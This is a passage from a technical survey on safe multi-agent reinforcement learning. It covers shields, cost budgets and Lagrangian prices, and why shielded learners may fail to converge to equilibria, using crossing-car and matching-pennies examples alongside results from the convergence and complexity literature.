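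To choose the shares, LiRA copies the current state of training several times and continues each copy for a few updates under the proposed shares. It then estimates how changing the shares would affect the total reward, adjusts the shares to increase that reward, and discards the copies. This lets it compare shares without waiting for the agents to reach an equilibrium.

The same idea can be used to decide which car goes first at the crossing without removing any action. Suppose the shield makes both cars yield when both choose to go, but penalizes car 1 by 1 and car 2 by 3. Going is still dominant for car 1. Car 2 then gets 3 − 3 = 0 if it also chooses to go and 1 if it yields, so it yields. The only equilibrium is (go, yield), whereas equal penalties above 2 leave two equilibria. Cao and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this game, because its two outcomes are separate with no smooth path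 between them, but unequal penalties still select one.

The choice of priority can also affect the total reward. If car 1 had an urgent load and got 9 instead of 5 for going, giving it priority would raise the total from 6 to 10. Both outcomes would still be safe equilibria of the original game, so neither requirement would rule out the one with the lower total. The higher total would not make the split fair, since car 2 would still get 1.

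Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four tasks with between 3 and 400 agents, comparing it with equal shares and with a separate price for each agent. LiRA had the highest average total reward in all four. Its largest gain over equal shares was 29%, in a driving task. But the evidence for each task is weak. There were three training runs per task, or six for driving, and the gains over equal shares are only 1.0 to 1.3 times their standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. In the building task, three of the six neighbouring settings they tried did worse than equal shares.

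The building task also shows that some of the gain comes from better learning rather than a better choice of equilibrium. Three buildings had to keep comfortable temperatures while limiting their combined demand for electricity. In the episode the researchers examined, two of them often overcooled under equal shares. Either could have become more comfortable and reduced the shared cost by cooling less, so the buildings had not reached an equilibrium. LiRA gave these two shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and the third building 0.218. The first two then cooled less and became more comfortable, whereas at an equilibrium an agent with a larger share would normally have to give something up. The third building lost almost nothing.

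LiRA's budgets also allow violations. In the driving task, LiRA averaged 0.89 safety events per thousand steps against a limit of 1, and in an inventory task one of the two costs stayed above its budget under every method. A designer who needs an absolute guarantee would still have to add a shield. LiRA's shares are the same in every state, so they can't give one car priority at one crossing and the other car priority at the next.

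## Theory: why shielded learners need not converge

A shielded game usually has an equilibrium, but its learners may never reach one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call a full analysis of convergence "out of scope" because most multi-agent learning algorithms have no convergence guarantee even without a shield.

Adalat and colleagues prove that switching between certified contracts is safe, but add that this theorem "does not by itself give a convergence guarantee" for the algorithm that selects the contracts. With some settings, that algorithm never stops switching contracts. It scores each contract by its recent average reward plus an exploration bonus, which grows as the contract's usage count falls. After every block of episodes, it multiplies all the counts by a discount factor. If that factor is below 1, the count of an unused contract shrinks towards zero and its bonus grows without limit,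 so the algorithm must eventually try the contract again. Retrying contracts is sensible while the agents are still learning, because a contract's reward changes as their policies improve, but it also means that the agents' menus keep changing throughout training. Without the bonus, the switching can stop, possibly at a poor contract.

### One learner and a fixed mask

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it makes the update

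Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η is the learning rate, r the reward and s′ the next state. Under a mask, the maximum covers only the actions a′ that the mask permits in s′.

Watkins and Dayan's 1992 convergence proof still works with this change. On average, the update moves the table of estimates Q towards a new table T(Q), whose entries are the expected values of r + γ max Q(s′, a′). A fixed mask only shortens the list of actions in the maximum, so if two tables differ by at most d in every entry, the tables that T produces from them still differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, exactly one table satisfies T(Q) = Q. The estimates converge to it with probability 1, provided that the learner tries every permitted action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

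When a second agent is learning, r and s′ also depend on that agent's actions, so T changes whenever its policy does. Suppose the shield in the crossing game makes both cars yield when both choose to go, and charges each a penalty of 4. Car 1 then does better by going if car 2 chooses to go less than half the time, and by yielding if car 2 chooses to go more than half the time. As car 2 responds to car 1, that frequency changes, and so do the values car 1 is trying to estimate. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues say that single-agent convergence proofs don't carry over because of this non-stationarity.

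### What one convergence proposition assumes

Chatterji and Acar list convergence guarantees for their shielded Q-learning among their contributions, and they run the algorithm with several agents. They state in a proposition that, given perfect safety information, the algorithm converges to an optimal safe policy if the learner uses a table or linear function approximation. They spell out the assumptions in the appendix version of the proposition.

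The proposition assumes a finite Markov decision process, which has one set of actions, one reward function and fixed transition probabilities. An agent in a Markov game faces such a process only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. The proposition therefore covers a single learner, possibly among agents that have stopped learning, but not several agents learning at once.

The proposition also assumes perfect safety information, which makes every safety rating either 0 or 1. The learner then takes only actions rated 1, so its safety penalty is −log 1 = 0 and the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning with the actions rated 0 masked out. The shield for the mixed equilibrium in Stag Hunt doesn't meet this condition because its ratings are fractions that depend on an agent's last 50 actions, so the proposition wouldn't cover it even with one learner.

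The learner's behaviour must also avoid unsafe actions, try every safe action infinitely often and converge to the shielded policy. The last requirement is part of what a convergence theorem should prove. Assuming it is harmless for a single Q-learner, because Watkins and Dayan's proof doesn't need it. With several learners, however, proving convergence is the main difficulty, and this requirement would assume it.

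The remaining conditions, a table of values and suitable learning rates, are standard. For linear function approximation, Chatterji and Acar rely on a result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy about estimating the value of a fixed policy. But Q-learning keeps changing the policy it evaluates, and with linear function approximation it can diverge even for a single agent, so this part of the proposition is too strong. For neural networks, Chatterji and Acar say global convergence remains an open problem.

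### A shield that permits everything

No proof can show that shields make learning converge in general. Suppose an algorithm were proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game with a valid shield. Any finite Markov game can be given a safety specification that forbids nothing. A shield for that specification never changes an action or imposes a penalty, so the shielded game is identical to the original. The algorithm would therefore have to converge in every finite Markov game, even without a shield.

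We can turn any game into the shielded version of a larger game by giving every agent an extra action, "crash", that the specification forbids in every state. The shield then has something to block at every step, and the actions it permits make up the original game. This includes games in which a learning algorithm fails to converge, so a convergence guarantee has to come from the learning rule and from special properties of the game or the shield.

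### Matching pennies with a blocked crash

In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 gets 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and agent 2 gets the opposite. Suppose each agent also has a crash action that gives both agents −10, and a pre-posed shield removes that action from both agents' options. The four remaining joint actions are safe, so no violation can occur. The only equilibrium is for each agent to choose heads with probability 1/2.

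Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose heads. Agent 1 expects (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and agent 2 expects the negative of this. At each step, both agents simultaneously adjust their own probability by η times the slope of their own expected payoff. With x = p − ½ and y = q − ½, the update is

x′ = x + 4ηy and y′ = y − 4ηx.

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²).

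For η = 0.05, every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.04. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the agents circle the equilibrium about once every 32 steps and drift outwards until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1 on step 86. If the agents clip their probabilities to the range from 0 to 1, they then stay at least 0.5 from the equilibrium, because a clipped probability is itself 0.5 from one half and every step without clipping increases the distance. The best-response gap starts at 0.2 and never falls below 0.5 after step 86. The agents' total reward and the number of violations are both zero throughout, so neither curve shows that the agents are failing to converge.

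Smaller steps slow the agents' drift away from the equilibrium but don't reverse it. If the learning rates shrink as Watkins and Dayan's proof requires, and the agents start close enough to the equilibrium to stay inside the range, their distance from it levels off above zero while they keep circling. Estimating the slopes from sampled games doesn't bring them closer either, because unbiased noise increases the expected squared distance as long as the agents stay inside the range.

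### Learning without knowing the others' rewards

Matching pennies defeats one learning rule. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled out a whole class. They call a rule uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy using its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not the other players' payoff functions. They consider rules of the form

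dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x contains all the players' strategies and uᵢ is player i's payoff function. Their theorem states that no such rule converges to the equilibrium in every game of certain families, even though each game in these families has only one equilibrium.

In one family of games, three players are arranged in a circle, and each chooses left or right and wants to differ from the next player. Player i gets aᵢ for choosing left when the next player chooses right, 1 for choosing right when the next player chooses left, and 0 for a match. All the aᵢ are close to 1. In equilibrium each player must be indifferent between left and right, so player 1 chooses left with probability a₃/(1 + a₃), which depends on player 3's payoffs.

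Suppose a₁ and a₂ are 1. For any probability y near one half, some value of a₃ puts the equilibrium at (y, ½, ½), and player 1 must stay still there. Player 1's rule can't depend on a₃, so player 1 must also stay still at (y, ½, ½) when a₃ is 1, even though the equilibrium is then at (½, ½, ½). Near that equilibrium, player 1's movement therefore doesn't respond to its own probability, and the same is true of the other two players. The matrix that describes how small disturbances grow or shrink then has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability requires them all to have negative real parts, so the equilibrium can't be stable. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) uses the same construction to study learning in quantum games.

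Adding a crash action to this game and blocking it with a shield changes nothing. A shield built from a safety specification contains no information about the other agents' rewards, so player 1 still lacks that information.

The theorem covers only smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend on the current strategies alone, and it requires the equilibrium to be stable in the sense that small disturbances die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in some special families, including two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. Other uncoupled rules converge to correlated equilibria, such as the one a traffic light creates. The theorem also doesn't apply to teams with a common reward, because all agents then have the same payoff function.

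In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) studied random rules for repeated games, some of which reach approximate equilibria with probability 1. In their 2003 paper, however, they describe the known general methods as variants of exhaustive search, which is of little use in a large Markov game.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) considers a weaker form of stability, in which learners stay near an equilibrium without being pulled into it. In its two-by-two examples, a mixed equilibrium is stable in this sense if no other outcome would be better for both players, and unstable otherwise. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is stable because one player's gain is the other's loss. In continuous time, the players would circle it at a constant distance, but finite steps push them outwards. The mixed equilibrium of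 the crossing game with a penalty of 4 is unstable because each car expects 2 there but would get 3 if both yielded. This instability helps because it drives the cars towards one of the pure equilibria, where they would be safe even without the shield.

### Equilibria that form a loop

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) removed the limit on information, letting learning rules use every player's payoffs, but required the rules to be continuous, deterministic and without memory. They studied a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop of six edges, and proved that no such rule can have exactly these equilibria as its long-run behaviour. Under any such rule, some players must end up cycling, settle somewhere that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium.

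A rule that kept every point of the loop fixed and steadily drew all other points towards it would have to shrink the space of all strategies onto the loop without tearing it. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the strategy space has none.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that Milionis and colleagues summarise their result too broadly when they say that, in some games, any dynamics has starting points that don't lead to an equilibrium. A rule that moves the players in a straight line towards one chosen equilibrium converges from every starting point in every game. The impossibility theorem applies only if every equilibrium stays fixed and a single measure of progress decreases along every path and has the same value at all connected equilibria.

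The game is also degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain exact ties that would disappear if the numbers changed slightly. Milionis and colleagues partly answer this objection with a result about approximate equilibria. For a set of games with positive measure, no rule converges in their sense to the set of strategies with a best-response gap of at most ε. Their calculations establish this for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

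Ties also arise more readily in shielded games. When a post-posed shield replaces one joint action with another without a penalty, both have exactly the same payoffs. If such a shield at the crossing always stops car 2, every probability of going is an equilibrium strategy for car 2. These equilibria form a line segment rather than a loop, so the theorem doesn't rule out convergence. However, the usual reassurance that almost all games are non-degenerate doesn't apply.

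For non-degenerate games, Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that always converge, but even one step is hard to compute. Moving straight towards an equilibrium requires finding it first, and computing Nash equilibria is among the hardest problems in the complexity class PPAD. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but computer scientists don't expect a fast general method for finding one. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a rule with quickly computable steps that converges in all games would make every problem in PPAD easy, even if the rule needed exponentially many steps. They prove this for the straight-line rule, but the general conjecture remains open.

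Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) found a similar loop in a simpler setting in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*. A first-order equilibrium only requires that no player can improve its payoff, to a first approximation, by making a small change. It is a common target when policies are neural networks, because a player's payoff may then have several peaks. In their two-player zero-sum game, each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is a quadratic function of all six. The first-order equilibria form a six-edged loop and one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule that keeps all these equilibria fixed can both make the set stable and attract every starting point to it.

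This barrier applies to gradient steps that keep the players within their permitted ranges, and to standard momentum and extragradient methods. It still holds if the payoffs change slightly. It doesn't apply to random or discontinuous methods, or to a method designed to reach one selected equilibrium, so it does not prove that practical training must fail.

### The cost of finding a stationary equilibrium

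Even a learning rule that converges might take too long to be useful. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, studied how long it takes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a plan for drawing joint actions such that no agent gains by ignoring the plan and following its own policy. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so finding a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard.

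In a game with a single state, linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the problem becomes PPAD-hard in discounted Markov games if the equilibrium must be stationary, meaning that play depends only on the current state. This holds even for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and error tolerance. The proof needs no further assumption if play must be an approximate equilibrium from every state. If it must be one only from the starting distribution, the proof relied on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which says roughly that it is hard to satisfy even most of the constraints in a certain type of circuit.

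OpenAI has since announced a proof of this conjecture, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) identifies this result as the original form of the conjecture, which is stronger than such hardness proofs need, but still treats the conjecture as an assumption. If the announced proof is correct, the second part of the 2022 result no longer needs an assumption either.

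*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when only one of two players controls the transitions between states and each player has two actions. Bowling and Veloso's theorem guarantees that such games have an equilibrium when the sets of policies are suitable, but this guarantee doesn't make the equilibrium easy to find.

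These results apply to shielded games because a shield can permit every action, which leaves the original game unchanged. Dividing the shield among the agents doesn't help, because when players take turns, the safe actions in each state already belong to a single agent. The results concern the worst case, so they don't show that a particular warehouse or crossing problem is hard, or that a slow algorithm never converges.

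Daskalakis and colleagues also gave an algorithm, SPoCMAR, that avoids the problem by learning policies that depend on the step number as well as the state. It finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium, in polynomial time, and the number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of agents. The agents can learn separately if they share a source of random numbers. These policies would also work with a shield that gives each agent its own menu of permitted actions, since every combination of permitted actions is safe however the agents correlate their choices.

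### Guarantees that survive a shield

The single-learner proof applies to a team if the agents share one reward and one learner chooses the joint action. Each safe joint action is then one action in a Markov decision process, whose state includes the shield's memory if it has one. Q-learning converges to the best safe joint policy under the usual conditions. Convergence may be very slow because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

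The proof no longer applies if the team members learn independently. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a team as a single decision-maker preserves the best achievable return but not the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent should pick. Suppose two cars share a reward of 10 if exactly one goes and 6 if both yield. Both (go, yield) and (yield, go) are optimal, but if each car picks the one in which it goes, both try to go and the shield has to intervene. Separate menus that give car 1 the right of way remove this ambiguity.

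They also remove the non-stationarity, because car 2 can only yield and car 1 therefore learns in a fixed environment. In the original crossing game, car 1's estimates converge to 5 for going and 3 for yielding. Brorholt and colleagues' cascading learning also gives each learner a fixed environment.

When several agents do learn at once, separate masks can preserve the structure on which a convergence theorem depends. A zero-sum game stays zero-sum if we delete some actions, because the rewards still add up to zero for every remaining joint action. The same is true of a potential game, in which a single function Φ tracks everyone's incentives:

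Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π).

In a potential game, whenever one agent changes its policy alone, its return changes by the same amount as the potential function Φ. The crossing game is an example, where Φ is 0 when both cars yield, 2 when exactly one goes and −9 when they crash. If this property holds for all policies, it also holds for those that the masks permit, so a theorem about all finite potential games also covers the shielded game.

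For this to work, the masks must stay fixed during training and depend only on the current state. If they depend on a shield's memory, the memory has to become part of the state. Adding it keeps a zero-sum game zero-sum, but the equation for Φ may have been established only for policies that ignore the memory. The theorem's other assumptions also have to hold in the shielded game. For example, the proof may require the agents to keep visiting every state, and a mask can cut off the only route to some of them.

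Even if a shield preserves a game's zero-sum structure, the agents need a suitable learning rule to converge. Matching pennies with the crash blocked is a zero-sum game, but simultaneous gradient steps still move the agents away from its equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues list several methods that provably converge in zero-sum games, including the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. In matching pennies with η = 0.05, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − 0.04 + 0.0016 = 0.9616, so the agents converge under the same shield.

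### How a shield can undo a guarantee

Penalizing individual agents can break both zero-sum and common-reward structure. If matching pennies has an added crash action, and a post-posed shield replaces agent 1's crash with heads and subtracts 1 from agent 1's reward, the two rewards sum to −1 instead of zero. In a team, penalizing only one agent means that the members no longer share the same reward. Replacing actions without a penalty preserves both structures, because all agents receive the rewards of the same executed joint action.

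A shield can more easily stop a game from being a potential game. If the shield at the crossing makes both cars yield and gives them equal penalties, the game keeps a potential function. If the penalties are unequal, no function Φ can satisfy the equation exactly. The same is true if the shield always stops the same car, even without a penalty. Without a potential function, the theorem for potential games no longer guarantees convergence, though the learners may still converge.

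A shield can even prevent learning from converging in a game where it would converge without one. Suppose again that car 1 is in no hurry, so it gets 5 if both cars yield but only 3 if it goes first. Without a shield, yielding is better for car 1 whatever car 2 does. Car 1 therefore learns to yield, car 2 learns to go, and play converges to (yield, go).

If a shield responds to (go, go) by making car 2 yield and penalizing it by 1, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' minimal-interference rule allows, the shielded game has these payoffs.

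| | Car 2 chooses to yield | Car 2 chooses to go |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 chooses to yield** | 5, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Car 1 chooses to go** | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |

If both cars yield, car 2 does better by going. Car 1 then does better by going too, because the shield will stop car 2. Once car 1 goes, car 2 does better by yielding to avoid the penalty, and then car 1 does better by yielding again. The only equilibrium is mixed, where car 1 chooses to go with probability 2/3 and car 2 with probability 1/2. Let x and y be the distances of these two probabilities from their equilibrium values. Each simultaneous gradient step of size 0.05 multiplies 3x² + 4y² by 1.03, so the probabilities spiral away from the equilibrium, although the cars never crash.

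Changing the shield during training causes a different problem, because it changes the game. A finite number of changes doesn't stop a single Q-learner from converging, since its convergence proof holds for any starting table of estimates and so applies from the last change onwards. But a shield that keeps learning may never reach a last change, and Adalat and colleagues' selection algorithm will not reach one while its counts fade and its exploration bonus stays on.

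## Algorithms that prove convergence to an equilibrium under safety constraints

Some algorithms are proven both to be safe and to converge to an equilibrium, but only in games with a helpful structure. The impossibility results apply to learning rules that must work in every game of a broad class. The methods below are limited to potential games, teams, zero-sum games with separate costs, games whose agents can learn in a fixed order, or games with smooth convex costs. Several also use a weaker definition of safety.

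### A limit on expected cost

Most of this theory uses a constrained Markov game, which adds a cost function to a Markov game. A joint action a in state s has a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1, and a joint policy π is feasible if its expected total cost over an episode of H steps stays within a limit α:

Vᶜ(π) = E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ α.

The usual goal is a generalized Nash equilibrium, where only deviations that keep the joint policy feasible count.

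If each collision costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, a limit of α = 0.1 on the expected cost allows an average of one collision every ten episodes, while a shield allows none. The two requirements are the same when α = 0, because a nonnegative cost averages zero only if it is zero with probability 1. However, many of the theorems assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. No policy can meet that assumption when α = 0, so those theorems don't cover absolute safety.

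### Taking turns in a potential game

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) applies constraints to potential games. It proves that a joint policy that maximizes the potential Φ among feasible policies is a generalized Nash equilibrium. This is because any feasible change that benefits the agent making it would also raise Φ, which is already at its maximum.

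Finding this maximum is intractable with many agents, so their algorithm, CA-CMPG, settles for any equilibrium:

1. The agents start from a feasible joint policy.
2. Each agent computes a policy within ε/2 of its best, assuming that the others keep theirs and that the joint policy must stay feasible.
3. If the largest gain is above ε/2, the agent with that gain switches to its new policy. The others keep their old ones.
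4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until no computed gain is above ε/2.

Step 2 is a single-agent problem with a cost limit, for which good algorithms exist. When the process stops, no agent can gain more than ε by a feasible change. With n agents, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the process takes at most 2nH/ε rounds, because every switch raises Φ by more than ε/2 and Φ can rise by at most nH in total. For example, two agents with six-step episodes would need at most 240 rounds for ε = 0.1.

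This version assumes the agents know the transition probabilities. Its theorem requires only a feasible start, so it also covers α = 0 if step 2 always returns an exactly feasible policy. In the crossing game, suppose both cars start by yielding. Each would gain 2 by going, so one of them, say car 1, switches. Car 2 then has no feasible alternative to yielding, and the process stops at (go, yield) without passing through an unsafe policy.

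A feasible starting policy can be hard to find. With a single cost function, dynamic programming can find the joint policy with the lowest cost, but it has to search the joint actions. Separate shields could also provide a starting policy, since agents that take only the actions their shields allow have zero collision cost. Feasibility matters at every later step too. Alatur and colleagues warn that the agents can get stuck at an infeasible policy if step 2 is allowed to exceed the limit even slightly.

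### Why putting a price on collisions can fail

The Lagrangian method is a more common approach. Like Cao and colleagues' LiRA, it penalizes the agents by an adjustable amount λ for each unit of cost. For any fixed λ, a constrained potential game becomes an ordinary potential game, for which independent learning algorithms already exist.

With a single agent, the best value of the penalized problem under the right penalty equals the best value of the constrained problem. Alatur and colleagues prove that this property, called strong duality, can fail with two agents, even if they share a reward. In their counterexample, each agent chooses A or B, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2.

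| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

Let x and y be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play B. The expected reward is 3 − x − y + 3xy, and the expected cost is xy. The best feasible choice is x = y = 1/√2 (about 0.71), which gives an expected reward of 4.5 − √2 (about 3.09).

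At price λ, the agents maximise 3 − x − y + 3xy − λxy. This is linear in x and in y, so its maximum is at a pure choice, either (A, A), worth 3, or (B, B), worth 4 − λ. When λ is below 1, the agents choose (B, B), whose cost is twice the limit. When λ is above 1, they choose (A, A) and earn 3, less than the 3.09 that the best feasible policy earns. At λ = 1 both pure choices are optimal but the best feasible policy is not, so no price leads the agents to choose it.

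The value of the dual problem also includes a credit of λ/2 for the permitted cost, so it is the minimum over λ of

max(3, 4 − λ) + λ/2.

The minimum is 3.5, at λ = 1. The agents could earn 3.5 if a device tossed a coin and told both to play A or both to play B, since the expected cost would be exactly 1/2. A single learner that chooses joint actions can randomise this way, but agents that randomise independently can't.

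This failure can make a Lagrangian method unsafe as well as suboptimal. If the multiplier oscillates around 1, the agents can alternate between (A, A) and (B, B). Their average cost over training may look acceptable, but their final policy could be (B, B), which incurs the cost every time.

The danger remains even when strong duality holds. If we change both rewards of 2 in the table to 3, the expected reward becomes 3 + xy, and strong duality holds with a value of 3.5. But at the optimal Lagrange multiplier of 1, the penalty cancels xy, so every joint policy solves the dual problem. These solutions include (B, B), which is infeasible, and x = y = 1/2, which is feasible, but each agent can gain from it by playing B more often.

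Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods have performed well in experiments with cooperative games, but leave open when these methods provably work.

### Learning the model while staying within the limit

When the agents don't know the transition probabilities, CA-CMPG needs samples, and its theorem needs more assumptions. The main one is that each agent can bring the expected cost down to α − ζ by itself, whatever the other agents do, for some positive margin ζ called the Slater constant.

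Two cars at a crossing meet this condition for any positive limit, because either can prevent a crash by yielding. Three cars at a crossing that only one can use at a time do not meet it, at least when the limit is below one crash per crossing, because if two of them always go, they crash whatever the third does.

If the agents have a simulator that can sample any action in any state, the number of samples they need grows in proportion to H⁸/(ε³ζ²), ignoring logarithmic factors and the sizes of the state and action sets. If they have to learn by acting while staying within the limit, it grows as H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²). The margin c is at most ζ, and whenever the other agents' policies are part of a feasible joint policy, each agent must have a policy that keeps the expected cost at or below α − c. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 8 in the first case and by 32 in the second.

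"Safe exploration" in this theorem means keeping the expected cost within the limit during training. Individual collisions can still happen.

Alatur and colleagues tested the version with known transitions. In one experiment, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid to a target, with a collision limit of 0.1. Their initial policy caused no collisions, but their final policy caused them in 10% of episodes, the most the limit allowed. In the other experiment, eight agents in a congestion game also began with zero cost and ended close to their limit of 0.5. Under a limit on expected cost, agents will accept more violations, up to the limit, if that increases their reward.

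The experiments also measured how much each agent could gain by switching to its computed best response. These gains fell to zero in both games, which is direct evidence of a generalized equilibrium, up to the accuracy of the solver. None of the shield experiments reported this measurement.

### Learning at the same time

CA-CMPG needs a coordinator to organise the agents' turns. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes this requirement with the iProxCMPG algorithm. Each agent observes the state, its own action and reward, and a cost that is the same for all agents.

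In each round, the agents look for a joint policy that improves the potential without moving far from their current policy πₜ. They try to maximise

Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η)

subject to

Vᶜ(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ α.

The constant η controls how far the policy can move, and β is a small safety margin. The original problem may have many local optima, but for a suitable η the distance terms give this one a single optimum.

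No agent knows Φ, but the gradient of Φ with respect to an agent's own policy equals the gradient of that agent's own return. The agents can therefore solve the problem by taking small steps simultaneously. Each agent moves its policy towards higher reward while the estimated cost is at most the limit plus a tolerance that shrinks over time, and towards lower cost otherwise. Both steps also pull the policy back towards πₜ.

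The convergence theorem assumes that the agents start strictly below the limit, that the constraints in every round's problem can be satisfied with a fixed margin, and that episodes can begin in any state the agents might visit. With exact gradients, the algorithm reaches an ε-approximate generalized equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. With sampled episodes, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε requires about 128 times as many samples.

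The theorem guarantees only that at least one policy produced during the run is an approximate equilibrium, and when the algorithm relies on samples, this holds only in expectation. The algorithm returns the last policy, which may not be an approximate equilibrium. The agents also have to run the same algorithm in sync and pick the same random index at the end of each round, which Jordan and colleagues concede may count as implicit coordination.

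The agents also aren't guaranteed to stay within the limit during training. They turn back only after their estimated cost is too high, and to estimate that cost they have to execute the policies they are testing.

The simulations modelled factories that had to meet a minimum production level and electricity producers that had to limit their total supply. In both, the potential levelled off and the agents approximately met the constraint. Jordan and colleagues describe this as convergence to a constrained equilibrium, but they plotted only the potential and the constraint, not how much an agent could gain by deviating.

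If separate menus of allowed actions are acceptable, a shield is simpler, because the agents then share no constraint while they learn. Alatur and colleagues cite a proof by Leonardos and colleagues that independent policy gradient reaches an ε-Nash policy in unconstrained Markov potential games, in about 1/ε² steps when rewards and transitions are known. The same method should work inside fixed menus that preserve the theorem's conditions. The agents would then reach an equilibrium of the shielded game while staying absolutely safe.

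### Two opponents with one budget

The duality problem does not arise in the zero-sum games that Ding and colleagues study, because the shared limit applies to a sum of separate costs, whereas the cost in the counterexample was the product xy.

Ding and colleagues describe each player's policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the probability of visiting each state and taking each action there. Expected costs are linear in these probabilities, so the feasible set is convex. In each episode, their algorithm goes through four steps:

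1. It estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes, along with the range of values that the data allow.
2. Each player takes a small step towards a better reward and a lower cost, weighting the cost by the current price λ and choosing optimistically within that range.
3. The algorithm adds the latest estimated excess over the budget to λ, or subtracts any shortfall, but never lets λ fall below zero.
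4. The players carry out their new policies and record what happens.

Both players pay the penalty, because the algorithm treats them as rivals for reward but partners in meeting the constraint.

The theorem assumes that some joint policy stays strictly within the budget. The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs must come from a fixed distribution. With high probability, the total excess cost and the regret after T episodes both grow no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average excess cost per episode therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

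This is a weak form of safety. An episode below the budget can cancel one above it, so two players who alternate between going over and under the budget by the same amount have almost no recorded violation. The bound also lets the total excess keep growing as training continues.

The regret bound is weak too, because it evaluates each player's policy only against the other player's equilibrium policy. In matching pennies, every policy does equally well against an opponent who plays heads half the time. If both players always chose heads, the regret would be zero, although one of them could raise its payoff from −1 to 1 by switching to tails. Ding and colleagues describe their result as the first non-asymptotic convergence proof for learning constrained Nash equilibria, but a bound on this regret doesn't prove that the policies approach an equilibrium, even on average.

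### Safety in every state

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) comes closest to combining a shield with an equilibrium proof. The agents share one reward and must keep h(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step, where h(s) is a function that is negative in unsafe states and non-negative elsewhere.

A shield's synthesis tool uses elimination to find the states from which a violation is inevitable. Li and Azizan's method instead improves a joint safety policy, whose only purpose is to avoid violations. The safety value of a state s under this policy is

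V_h(s) = the lowest value of γ_h^(t+1) h(sₜ) over all future steps t, starting from s₀ = s,

where γ_h is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The safety value is non-negative exactly when the policy never leads to a violation. The states where this holds form a controlled invariant set, which plays the same role as the winning region.

To enlarge this set, the agents take turns in a random order. In each state, an agent picks the action that leads to the highest safety value, given the others' latest choices. With nine agents and three actions each, they check 27 options per state instead of 19,683 joint actions. Taking turns doesn't shrink the joint state space, which usually still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

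Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium of the safety problem, in which no agent can improve the safety value by changing its safety policy alone. At such an equilibrium, the method can miss safe states that a central shield would find. Suppose two robots carry a beam towards a pillar. They are safe if both turn left or both turn right, but with any other combination they drop the beam or hit the pillar. If their initial safety policy is to go straight, neither can make them safe by turning alone, so the method classifies the state as unsafe. A central shield would find both safe turns because it checks joint actions.

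Each agent also has a task policy, which pursues the team's reward. The full algorithm, multi-agent dual policy iteration, repeats these steps:

1. The agents improve their safety policies and recompute the safe set.
2. Outside the safe set, each task policy copies the safety policy.
3. Inside it, the agents take turns improving their task policies. Each chooses the action with the highest long-term reward among those that keep the next state in the safe set, given the others' current actions.

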